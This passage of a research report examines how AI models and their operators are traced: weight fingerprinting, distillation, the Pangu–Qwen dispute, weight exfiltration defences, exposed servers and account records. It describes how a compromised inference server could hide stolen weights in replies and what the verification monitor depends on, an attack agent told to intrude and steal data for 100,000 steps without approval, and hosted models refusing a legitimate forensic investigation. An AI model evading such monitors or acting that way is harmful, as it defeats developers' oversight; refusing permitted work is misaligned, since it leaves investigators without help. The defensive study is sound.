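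A typical base model would have far fewer true matches. Hu and colleagues, for example, collected 160 derivatives of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. If those were the only ones, a test with Stemma's detection rate would find about 140 of them, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged models would be a real derivative. The same match would be much stronger evidence if the investigator had tested only one model and had a separate reason to suspect it.

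Errors also accumulate when one suspect model is tested against many possible parents. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1 per cent chance of a false match for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 39 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that existing tests do become more likely to produce a false match as the list of candidates grows. They developed a procedure that considers all the candidates together and can return several ancestors, one or none.

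The procedure first measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's on up to 100,000 unfinished sentences. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than would be expected if all the candidates were equally distant. The test shuffles the measurements among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled candidate is at least as close. If that happens in no more than 5 per cent of the shuffles, the procedure adds the closest candidate to the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none passes.

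Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough sentences, the finished set will contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee does not limit how many non-ancestors the set contains, so a set of all the candidates would satisfy it too. The evidence that the sets stay small comes from experiments with 455 models of up to 3 billion weights. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96 per cent of tests and had 2.1 members on average.

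That is a very good result, but TokenPrint's findings cast doubt on how widely it applies. A candidate could stand out because it shares training data with the suspect rather than because it is an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues drew their unrelated candidates at random, whereas those in a real dispute would probably be similar models from competing developers. They acknowledge that a longer candidate list is more likely to contain a model that resembles the true source, such as one from the same family.

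The procedure can return several ancestors, which should help with merged models, since a test that returns only the best match will miss at least one parent. But the two-ancestor cases in the experiments came from chains, in which someone fine-tuned a model that was itself a derivative, so they don't show how well the procedure would find both parents of a merge.

### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. The name causes confusion because many "distilled" models also have a parent, the model whose weights they started from. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, the parents, on text from its own R1, the teacher.

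The fingerprints mostly detect inherited weights. All five models in TokenPrint's ranking test were R1 distillations, and it identified Qwen and Llama models as their bases. Stemma's collection includes a Mistral model whose name indicates that it was distilled from a DeepSeek model, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a relative of Mistral. A high score for this model would be correct by their definition but would reveal nothing about its teacher.

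Xu and Sheng also tested an R1 distillation, which scored 0.53 to 0.63 against other, unpruned Llama derivatives. They attribute the low scores to distillation not preserving the original parameters. But this model started from Llama's weights, so a more likely explanation is that heavy retraining moved those weights far from their original values.

Detecting the teacher is much harder. Wu and colleagues compared the first words of answers from DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as the teacher, with those of 13 smaller models. Two of the R1 students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 85 per cent of the sentences, but so did a model from InternLM, and two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed on 86 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference between the students as a group and the other models (p = 0.13). One student did show a trace of the teaching, agreeing with DeepSeek-V3 on 79 per cent of the sentences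 while its Llama relative agreed on 69 per cent. An investigator could measure that increase only by knowing which model the student had started from.

Researchers don't agree on whether a student model is a derivative if it copies no weights from its teacher. Ajibode and colleagues count distillation, along with fine-tuning and compression, as a way to make a child model from a parent. Hu and colleagues define a derived model as one made by processing an existing model after its release, which seems to exclude a student trained from scratch.

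The term "derivative" is clearer when reserved for models with inherited weights. A student does not automatically inherit defects in the teacher's weights, as a copy would, though it may learn the same bad behaviour. A developer who trains a student may still break the teacher's terms of use, even though the student is not a derivative. Evidence of a breach is more likely to be in the teacher's account records than in the student's weights, and the same is true when a government accuses a company of distillation.

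### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, a model that Huawei had released a few days earlier. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses a fingerprint to argue that Huawei built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch. Yoon and colleagues believe Huawei used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each token.

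Yoon and colleagues' method requires the weights, which Huawei had published. Each layer of a language model contains four tables of numbers that control attention, the process by which the model relates words to one another. For each table, they calculate the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread, and track how it changes from the first layer to the last. They then calculate the correlation between the resulting curves for two models. A correlation of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together exactly.

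For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations for the four tables were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also examined models with known ancestry, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly made by upcycling a smaller one. Its curves remained very similar to its parent's.

The accusers also cited as evidence a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost.

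Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab described Pangu Pro MoE as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*) and told Reuters that its developers had followed the licences. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not contact HonestAGI or find out who was behind it.

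The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate one. They also found correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 between different Qwen models, which they describe as natural variation among models with a common training method. If a common method can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is not far outside the range for models that didn't copy each other's weights. The accusers' strongest point is that Huawei and Alibaba were supposed to have worked separately, with different hardware and data.

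The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code, which is consistent with Huawei's statement. It is weaker evidence that Huawei used Qwen's weights, because the code for running a model is separate from the weights and a developer can reuse one without the other.

### Using a fingerprint as evidence

A fingerprint alone can't settle a dispute like this one. Qwen2.5-14B is an open-weight model, so using its weights is not theft, and whether any use by Huawei was wrongful depends on the licence and on what Huawei told the public. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had violated copyright and had made false statements in its technical report and about its investment in training. Proof of descent would be highly relevant to the allegation of false statements, but a court would still have to read the licence to decide the copyright claim.

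Fingerprint evidence seems strong enough to justify demanding more. An output test such as Stemma could support a request for a hosted model's weights, and a close match between weights could support a request for training logs, early versions of the model or signed records of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues recommend considering their score together with licensing and development records, rather than basing attribution or enforcement on it alone. The case would be stronger if several methods that measure different things agreed, and if the accuser had chosen the suspect and the cut-off before seeing the score.

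An accused developer can use the same methods in its defence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a "non-infringement score", the proportion of shuffles in which a candidate comes out at least as close to the suspect as the closest candidate did without shuffling. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and was close to zero for real derivatives. However, a high score covers only the candidates included in the test, and a test that was bad at detecting ancestors would also give high scores.

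Even if a developer admits that its model was derived from another, or a court finds that it was, the fingerprint identifies only the source model. Anyone could have downloaded Qwen's weights and altered them, so evidence that a particular company did so has to come from elsewhere. What the law requires of a company that modifies a model is a separate question.

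## Stolen weights and openly released weights

A developer that keeps its weights on servers it controls knows where they are, and can look up or close the account behind every outside request. Once someone else has the weights, they can run as many instances as their hardware allows, and the developer gets no record of them.

The new holder also has little reason to sign, attest or register the copy. A thief who did any of these could create evidence of the theft, and someone who lawfully downloads an open-weight model gains little from the effort.

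Stolen weights can also be more dangerous than the product the developer sells. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters for blocking dangerous requests, and only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. A thief who took the weights would have the model behind both products, without the filters or the restrictions on who can use it.

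### RAND's five security levels

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights from their owner's systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent it. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop at each level.

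| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly those of states |
| SL5 | The same organisations' top-priority operations |

The top two levels differ in how much the attacker wants the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a May 2026 first draft of a standard for the highest level, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level.

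In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic says it protects the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not extend this claim to state programmes that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers more people than the term suggests. It includes anyone at Anthropic who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to steal the weights. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion eight days before it first activated this tier of protection. On this description, Anthropic seems to be near SL3 against outside criminals but short of it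 against its own staff.

According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report has the same exclusions and adds that no developer of frontier models can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding data centres from providers whose security varies and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make it harder for thieves to get what they want through an ordinary account, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

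Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

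The February report lists ten security controls, some of which would also help an investigator after a theft. A second employee has to approve any request for access to weights, only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and central logs record activity across the company. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes slow and easier to notice. These records could help show who took the weights, but they cover only Anthropic's own systems, so they contain nothing about where the copy went next or who is running it.

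### Checking replies for stolen data

A limit on outgoing data works less well on the servers that answer customers, because those servers must send large amounts of text every day. An attacker who controlled one could try to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary replies. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, studied how to limit this kind of theft. They assume the attacker controls the server completely, can change any reply, and has an outside accomplice who sends the requests.

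The defence uses the same seed-based check as Token-DiFR. A gateway logs each request and reply with the seed and the exact model version. A separate server takes a random sample of the logged replies and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.

In the experiments, with the seed fixed, rounding could change an honest server's choice of token at only about 2 per cent of positions. To avoid detection, an attacker must choose tokens that the checker would accept. Rinberg and colleagues count the acceptable tokens to get an upper limit on how much information can leak, whatever method the attacker uses. A position can carry no information if the checker would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two.

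They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. The main result is that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the check cut possible leakage to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

### The false-positive rate and the 200 days

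Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1 in 100) in their abstract, but as 10⁻² per cent (1 in 10,000) in their list of contributions. The lower figure is probably right, because their graphs show the rate in per cent and the per cent sign seems to have been left out of the abstract.

The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 1 in 100, an honest reply of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average. At 1 in 10,000, there would be an average of one false flag in every 20 such replies. Even that is a lot for a service with millions of users, so a security team would have to combine the flags by user, machine or period before acting on them. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to do this, and don't measure how often it would lead to a false alarm about a particular user or server.

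There are two more reasons to be careful with the lower figure. First, the method sorts tokens into "safe", "suspicious" and "dangerous", and the false-positive rate counts only honest tokens that it labels dangerous. In the main result, up to 0.5 per cent of tokens could also be labelled suspicious. Second, the sample is fairly small. Five hundred replies of up to 500 tokens make at most 250,000 tokens, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 amounts to about 25 tokens.

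The estimate of how much the check slows a thief is simple arithmetic. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If an attacker could use all of that traffic, the theft would take one day. With usable leakage cut to 0.5 per cent, the attacker could get out only 5 gigabytes a day, and 1,000 divided by 5 is 200 days. The leakage in the main result is below 0.5 per cent, so the theft would take more than 200 days. (Rinberg and colleagues write the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure works only with gigabytes.)

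Many data centres respond to incidents within hours or days, so a delay of 200 days would give a security team much more time to find the intruder. Rinberg and colleagues also argue that a thief who needs months or years to copy the weights may end up with a model that is no longer worth having. This is a good argument about commercial value, since newer models quickly replace old ones, but it is weaker for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that model would be just as dangerous after the delay.

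### What the check has to trust

The result depends on several other parts of the system being secure:

- The checking server has to run its code honestly, and must not become a way out for the weights itself.
- The logs have to include every message that leaves, and nobody can be able to change them unnoticed.
- The attacker must not be able to predict or influence which replies the server will check.
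- The random numbers used to choose tokens have to come from a source that the attacker can't control.

Rinberg and colleagues aren't consistent about who can control the random seed. In their main description of the threat, outside users can choose it, but in an appendix they assume that no attacker can influence it and warn that the protection gets much weaker otherwise. A company using the method would do better to follow the appendix, where they also advise against letting users set seeds.

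If these conditions hold, the company needs to check only a small share of its traffic. If 1 per cent of messages contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Whether a sample that includes such a message leads to an alarm depends on how the company combines its flags.

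The method covers only one way to steal a model. It doesn't cover copying the weights from a developer's machine or a backup, stealing the hardware, distillation, or signals hidden in the timing of replies. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft the text. Rinberg and colleagues therefore present the check as one part of a larger security system, and say it detects theft rather than preventing it.

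Anthropic has started to build something similar. In an October 2026 update, it described a prototype for "inference verification", and it now signs all its internal token traffic for this purpose. Anthropic had found one rare, harmless fault through the signing, a side benefit of the kind Rinberg and colleagues expected.

### How people recognised the LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The two best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had been given access. Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Approved researchers could easily confirm that the files were real by comparing them with their official copies. The match didn't show who had leaked them, because many people had received the same files.

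Miqu was harder to recognise because the public had no official copy to compare it with. An anonymous account uploaded the compressed model to Hugging Face in January 2024. Users had to judge it by its behaviour, and many noticed that its answers and preferred prompt format resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

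Mistral could therefore trace the leak to a customer. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped. It could have identified the source if each customer's copy had a different mark, but a shared mark would only have shown that the model was Mistral's.

In both cases, people could study the files because the leaker had made them public. Someone who steals weights for private use has no reason to publish them. If they offer the model as a service, an output test might still link it to its source. If they run it only on their own machines, outsiders may have nothing to test.

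### Few known thefts, and why that is weak evidence

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a major developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest published case involved unauthorized access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip in April 2026, closed it off within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had taken any weights.

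Companies don't always disclose breaches publicly. In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how its technology worked, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public found out only through press reports the following year.

That breach also shows the limits of tracking weights, because stolen know-how can be very valuable even without any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. If a competitor used it to train a new model, that model would have different weights, so neither a hash nor a fingerprint of inherited weights would connect it to the original developer's model.

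### Open-weight models

The RAND levels are of little use for open-weight models, because nobody has to steal them. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, sets such models aside as "a whole other situation". Once the files are public, people can copy them from each other as well as from the developer. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the count doesn't show who has a model or how many copies exist, since one person can download it many times, or download it once and install it on a thousand machines. The count is also easy to inflate, as the fake Privacy Filter repository showed.

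Developers can't see some lawful copies of their models, such as the one Hugging Face used to help analyse a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. The hosted language models it tried first refused to help. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* explains that the material was full of real attack commands, and the vendors' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

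Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, left the company. Z.ai wouldn't have known about this use if Hugging Face hadn't written about it. An attacker running the same model would have the same privacy. A rule requiring every copy to report back to its developer would remove that privacy for both the company and the attacker, so it is hard to treat the lack of records as simply a flaw in open-weight models.

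### Counting exposed servers

Researchers can find some of the machines that run open-weight models by scanning the internet. Many of these machines use Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, but owners can open it to the internet, and many do so without requiring a password.

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ enormously. In September 2025, Cisco's researchers reported just over 1,100, about a fifth of which had a model ready to answer. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. The counts probably differ mostly because Cisco's researchers briefly searched an existing index, while SentinelOne and Censys added up all the hosts they had seen over 293 days. Far fewer than 175,000 servers would have been online at any one time.

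A running total can also count the same machine more than once, because many home internet connections change address from time to time. Some of the servers may be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Both errors make the count of exposed machines too high.

However, the count is almost certainly far lower than the number of people who run open-weight models. A scan can't find a laptop behind an ordinary home router or a company server behind a firewall, and a search for Ollama misses machines that use other software. The scan mainly finds servers whose owners were careless, and anyone who wanted to hide a stolen model would be unlikely to be among them. It also doesn't identify the people using the servers it finds.

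### Hijacked servers

The owner of an exposed server may not be the person using it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec discovered in summer 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers took it for a real model and sent it the full instructions for their agent.

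The model's instructions were to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec calls the case LLMjacking, the theft of access to someone else's model. Earlier thieves might have used that access just to get free answers, but here the model was supposed to plan and run the attack.

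Using someone else's server has advantages for the attackers over using their own account with a vendor. The server's owner pays for the computing, no vendor can ban the attackers, and they stay anonymous. In attribution terms, the attackers are the operators of the instance, while the owner only supplies the machine. An investigator who traced the model to that machine would find the owner, who is also a victim.

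The same tool also looks for gateways that connect a company's staff to its paid accounts with commercial vendors. If attackers use one, the vendor's records will show the company's account, and the vendor may well suspect the company. So the problem isn't limited to open-weight models, though a vendor can at least close the account.

Symantec's evidence shows what the attackers were trying to do, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, and Markovic gives no number of hijacked servers. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period, but most were scans, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. The number of addresses doesn't show how many attackers there were, either. A day after the agent's instructions arrived, a different address sent a second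 request for the model to decode a command that would have installed mining software.

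## Account, cloud and hardware records that name an operator

When investigators identify who ran an instance, the name usually comes from business records rather than from the model. Companies keep these records when someone opens or pays for an account, creates an access key, rents a server or buys a chip. Police and courts have used such records in fraud and hacking cases for decades. But each record identifies only the next person or company in the chain leading to the operator.

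### From an internet address to a customer

Suppose an agent logs in to an online shop with a stolen password and orders goods. The shop's log shows the time and source internet address of the request. Public registries list the organisation responsible for each block of addresses, and this address belongs to a cloud company.

The cloud company can look up which customer's server had that address at that minute. The exact time matters because addresses pass from one customer to another. Here the customer is a small firm that hosts agents for its own users, so the investigator has to ask that firm which user's agent was running on the server. The firm has the user's email address and a record of their card payment. The bank that issued the card knows the cardholder's name and probably checked their identity when they opened the account.

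The model vendor has separate records. The agent's software sent each model call with an access key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The shop never sees the key, but the hosting firm may have it, and the vendor can use it to find the account and any prompts and replies it has kept. The prompts and replies could show whether the user asked for the theft or the agent picked up the instruction from a web page.

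Only the registry is open to everyone. The companies usually want a legal order before they release anything else. In the United States, a subpoena is generally enough to get a subscriber's name, address and means of payment from an internet provider, while the content of messages usually requires a warrant. Requests to companies abroad can take months, and the logs may be deleted by then.

| Record | Who holds it | Whom it can identify | Where the trail can break |
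|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address and time | The victim, and the internet provider or cloud company | The subscriber or the customer renting the server | Many households share one address, or the device at that address was hijacked |
| Cloud rental | The cloud company | The customer who rented the machine | The customer resells access or gave a false name |
| Access key and request log | The model vendor | The account that made the model calls | Someone stole or shared the key, or the vendor has deleted the log |
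| Payment | The bank or card company | The cardholder | The card was stolen or belongs to a middleman |
| Chip sale | The chip maker, server maker or distributor | The first buyer | The buyer resold the chip or rents it out |

Attempts to trace an operator often fail at the IP address. Lawfare describes a joint advisory of 23 April 2026 in which the UK and other governments warned of a "major shift" in how Chinese hackers operate. The hackers now send their traffic through large networks of compromised smart devices, which other groups sometimes manage. An address in such a network leads only to the owner of a hijacked device.

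### Identity checks at cloud companies

Banks must verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. According to Ansari, they see access to cloud computing as a chokepoint, much as banks are for money laundering.

In 2024, Heim and other colleagues extended the idea by proposing four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they would protect the systems and weights on their machines. As record-keepers, they would track how much computing each customer used. As verifiers, they would check what customers say about their work, and as enforcers, they could cut off customers who break the rules. Record-keeping is the most useful role for attribution. A cloud company already needs to know who rented which machine to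 send a bill, so a rule would mainly have to make it verify the customer's name and keep the record long enough.

Both proposals were designed for training large models, where a few identifiable customers rent thousands of chips for months. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to inference, since the same companies provide the machines, but points out that nobody has worked out how the checks would operate. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs.

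Someone who runs an agent on Claude is Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic is the cloud company's customer, so even a perfect identity check by the cloud company would identify only Anthropic. To identify the operator, the model vendor has to check its own users as well. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic now asks some users for photo ID and a live selfie.

One of the objections Ansari summarises is privacy, which he considers a bigger problem for inference than for training because monitoring individual queries reveals what people are asking about. This objection is much stronger when cloud companies act as verifiers than when they act as record-keepers, because checking a name when a customer opens an account doesn't require anyone to read that customer's prompts.

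Cost is another difficulty. An identity check adds almost nothing to the cost of a training contract worth millions of dollars, but it could easily cost more than a vendor earns from a student who spends a few dollars on model calls. A spending threshold would exempt the student but would also give people a reason to split their use among many small accounts.

The third objection is displacement. Ansari cites work arguing that capable open-weight models make chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run them without using the few large cloud companies, and that restricting these models may just move the risk elsewhere. This limits what KYC checks can achieve, but they are still worth having because the most capable models are available only from their vendors, and checks can cover those models even if they miss weaker ones.

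In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the identity checks also relied on an older order. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Ansari compared the main computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that all apply to training and none creates a duty for inference.

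### Six Chinese firms and the September 2026 advisory

Account records are central to the most prominent public attempt to identify users of hosted models. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning by late 2024.

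The advisory lists the American models that each firm used and the abilities the firm wanted to copy. It also describes how the firms got access, including through ordinary accounts, cloud companies, and intermediaries that strip out information about the user. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' signs of a campaign, such as groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

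These signs are good evidence that one organisation controls many accounts, but they don't identify it. A few details in the advisory come closer. StepFun allegedly ran its access through pools of employees' accounts. MiniMax allegedly tried to get Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to treat itself as a MiniMax product, and moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

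Anthropic had published more about its own methods in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said it had linked accounts to the firms through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If that is right, the match is much stronger evidence than a similar payment pattern, because it connects the accounts to particular people with a known employer.

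In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's totals for the three firms: over 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Many of the accounts may have looked normal individually, so the case depends on the links between them, and only Anthropic has the records that show those links.

Outsiders can check very little of this. SecureWorld's report on the advisory describes patterns of behaviour but gives no account names, payment records or internet addresses. Testing the Chinese models wouldn't settle the matter either, since fingerprints mostly detect inherited weights and are poor at identifying a distilled model's teacher.

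Anyone can check the dates in the advisory, and some of them don't fit. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list was available. The list also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, both after that period. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but the dates of the campaign would still need correcting.

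The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose outputs Moonshot could have trained on without an OpenAI account. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, since GPT-4o, for example, was available in time for R1. But they do suggest that the lists were assembled carelessly, and the lists shouldn't be treated as precise.

The advisory describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred this and present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the advisory, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by political leaders in Beijing.

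China's foreign ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That leaves no detailed rebuttal to compare with the accusation, though the companies' silence isn't an admission.

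The general claim that Chinese firms have distilled other companies' models seems likely to be true. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported it. Just Security adds that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. But the three vendors compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the vendors' logs. The evidence is also better for some firms than for others, and readers have to rely on the agencies' account of exactly what Z.AI did.

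The agencies advise vendors to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and couldn't find out why. The agencies also want vendors, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since a campaign spread across several services may not stand out on any one of them. SecureWorld observes that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

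### Resold access and stolen keys

A group of linked accounts may not belong to the company that uses them. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese developers of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Anthropic had described a single network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Zilan Qian argues in ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the White House and Anthropic both misunderstood the market they were describing.

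Qian describes the few accused developers as customers of a much larger trade in resold access, which operates openly on sites such as GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. The September advisory also mentions the resellers, known as transfer stations. A network of 20,000 accounts could therefore serve both one developer's distillation campaign and many people who just want to use Claude for work. If Qian is right, counting every exchange in such a network as distillation would exaggerate the campaign, and finding a firm's traffic there would not show that the firm had set up the accounts.

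Resale makes it harder to identify an operator from account records. Tom's Hardware, summarising Qian's research, reports that sellers divide one $200 subscription among dozens of users, so the vendor's log mixes many people's requests under one name. It also reports that some accounts were paid for with stolen cards, in which case the payment record leads to the victim of the theft. Photo ID is a better check, but it only identifies the person who verified the account, and Qian also found real people verifying accounts that others then used.

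Criminal hackers buy access in the same way. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a 24 November blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, and partly attributed their low cost to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

An attacker who runs an open model leaves no vendor record. If the attacker instead buys model access through a reseller, the reseller may have customer records that investigators can use, provided they can find the reseller and make it cooperate.

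Stolen keys also mislead investigators. The NCSC warns that attackers using AI can find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The vendor will log the thief's calls under the owner's account, as it does with calls through hijacked company gateways. A log entry is therefore good evidence of which key a request used, but much weaker evidence of who sent it. Investigators also need other evidence, such as a login from the owner's usual address or a pattern of earlier use.

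Identifying the attackers' software doesn't establish who they are. The NCSC named Artex as the tool attracting the most attention, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC also says these tools are noisy and easy to detect for now, which makes it easier to notice an attack and save the logs in time, but not to work out who was behind it.

### Checking where a chip is

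Large models need specialised chips. The companies that make and sell these chips know who first buys them, but often don't know where they go after that. Interest in tracking chips comes mainly from American export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China, and from evidence that smugglers evade the controls.

The leading proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel. As in remote attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. If a server in Singapore received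 an answer within 10 milliseconds, this would show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was not in Beijing.

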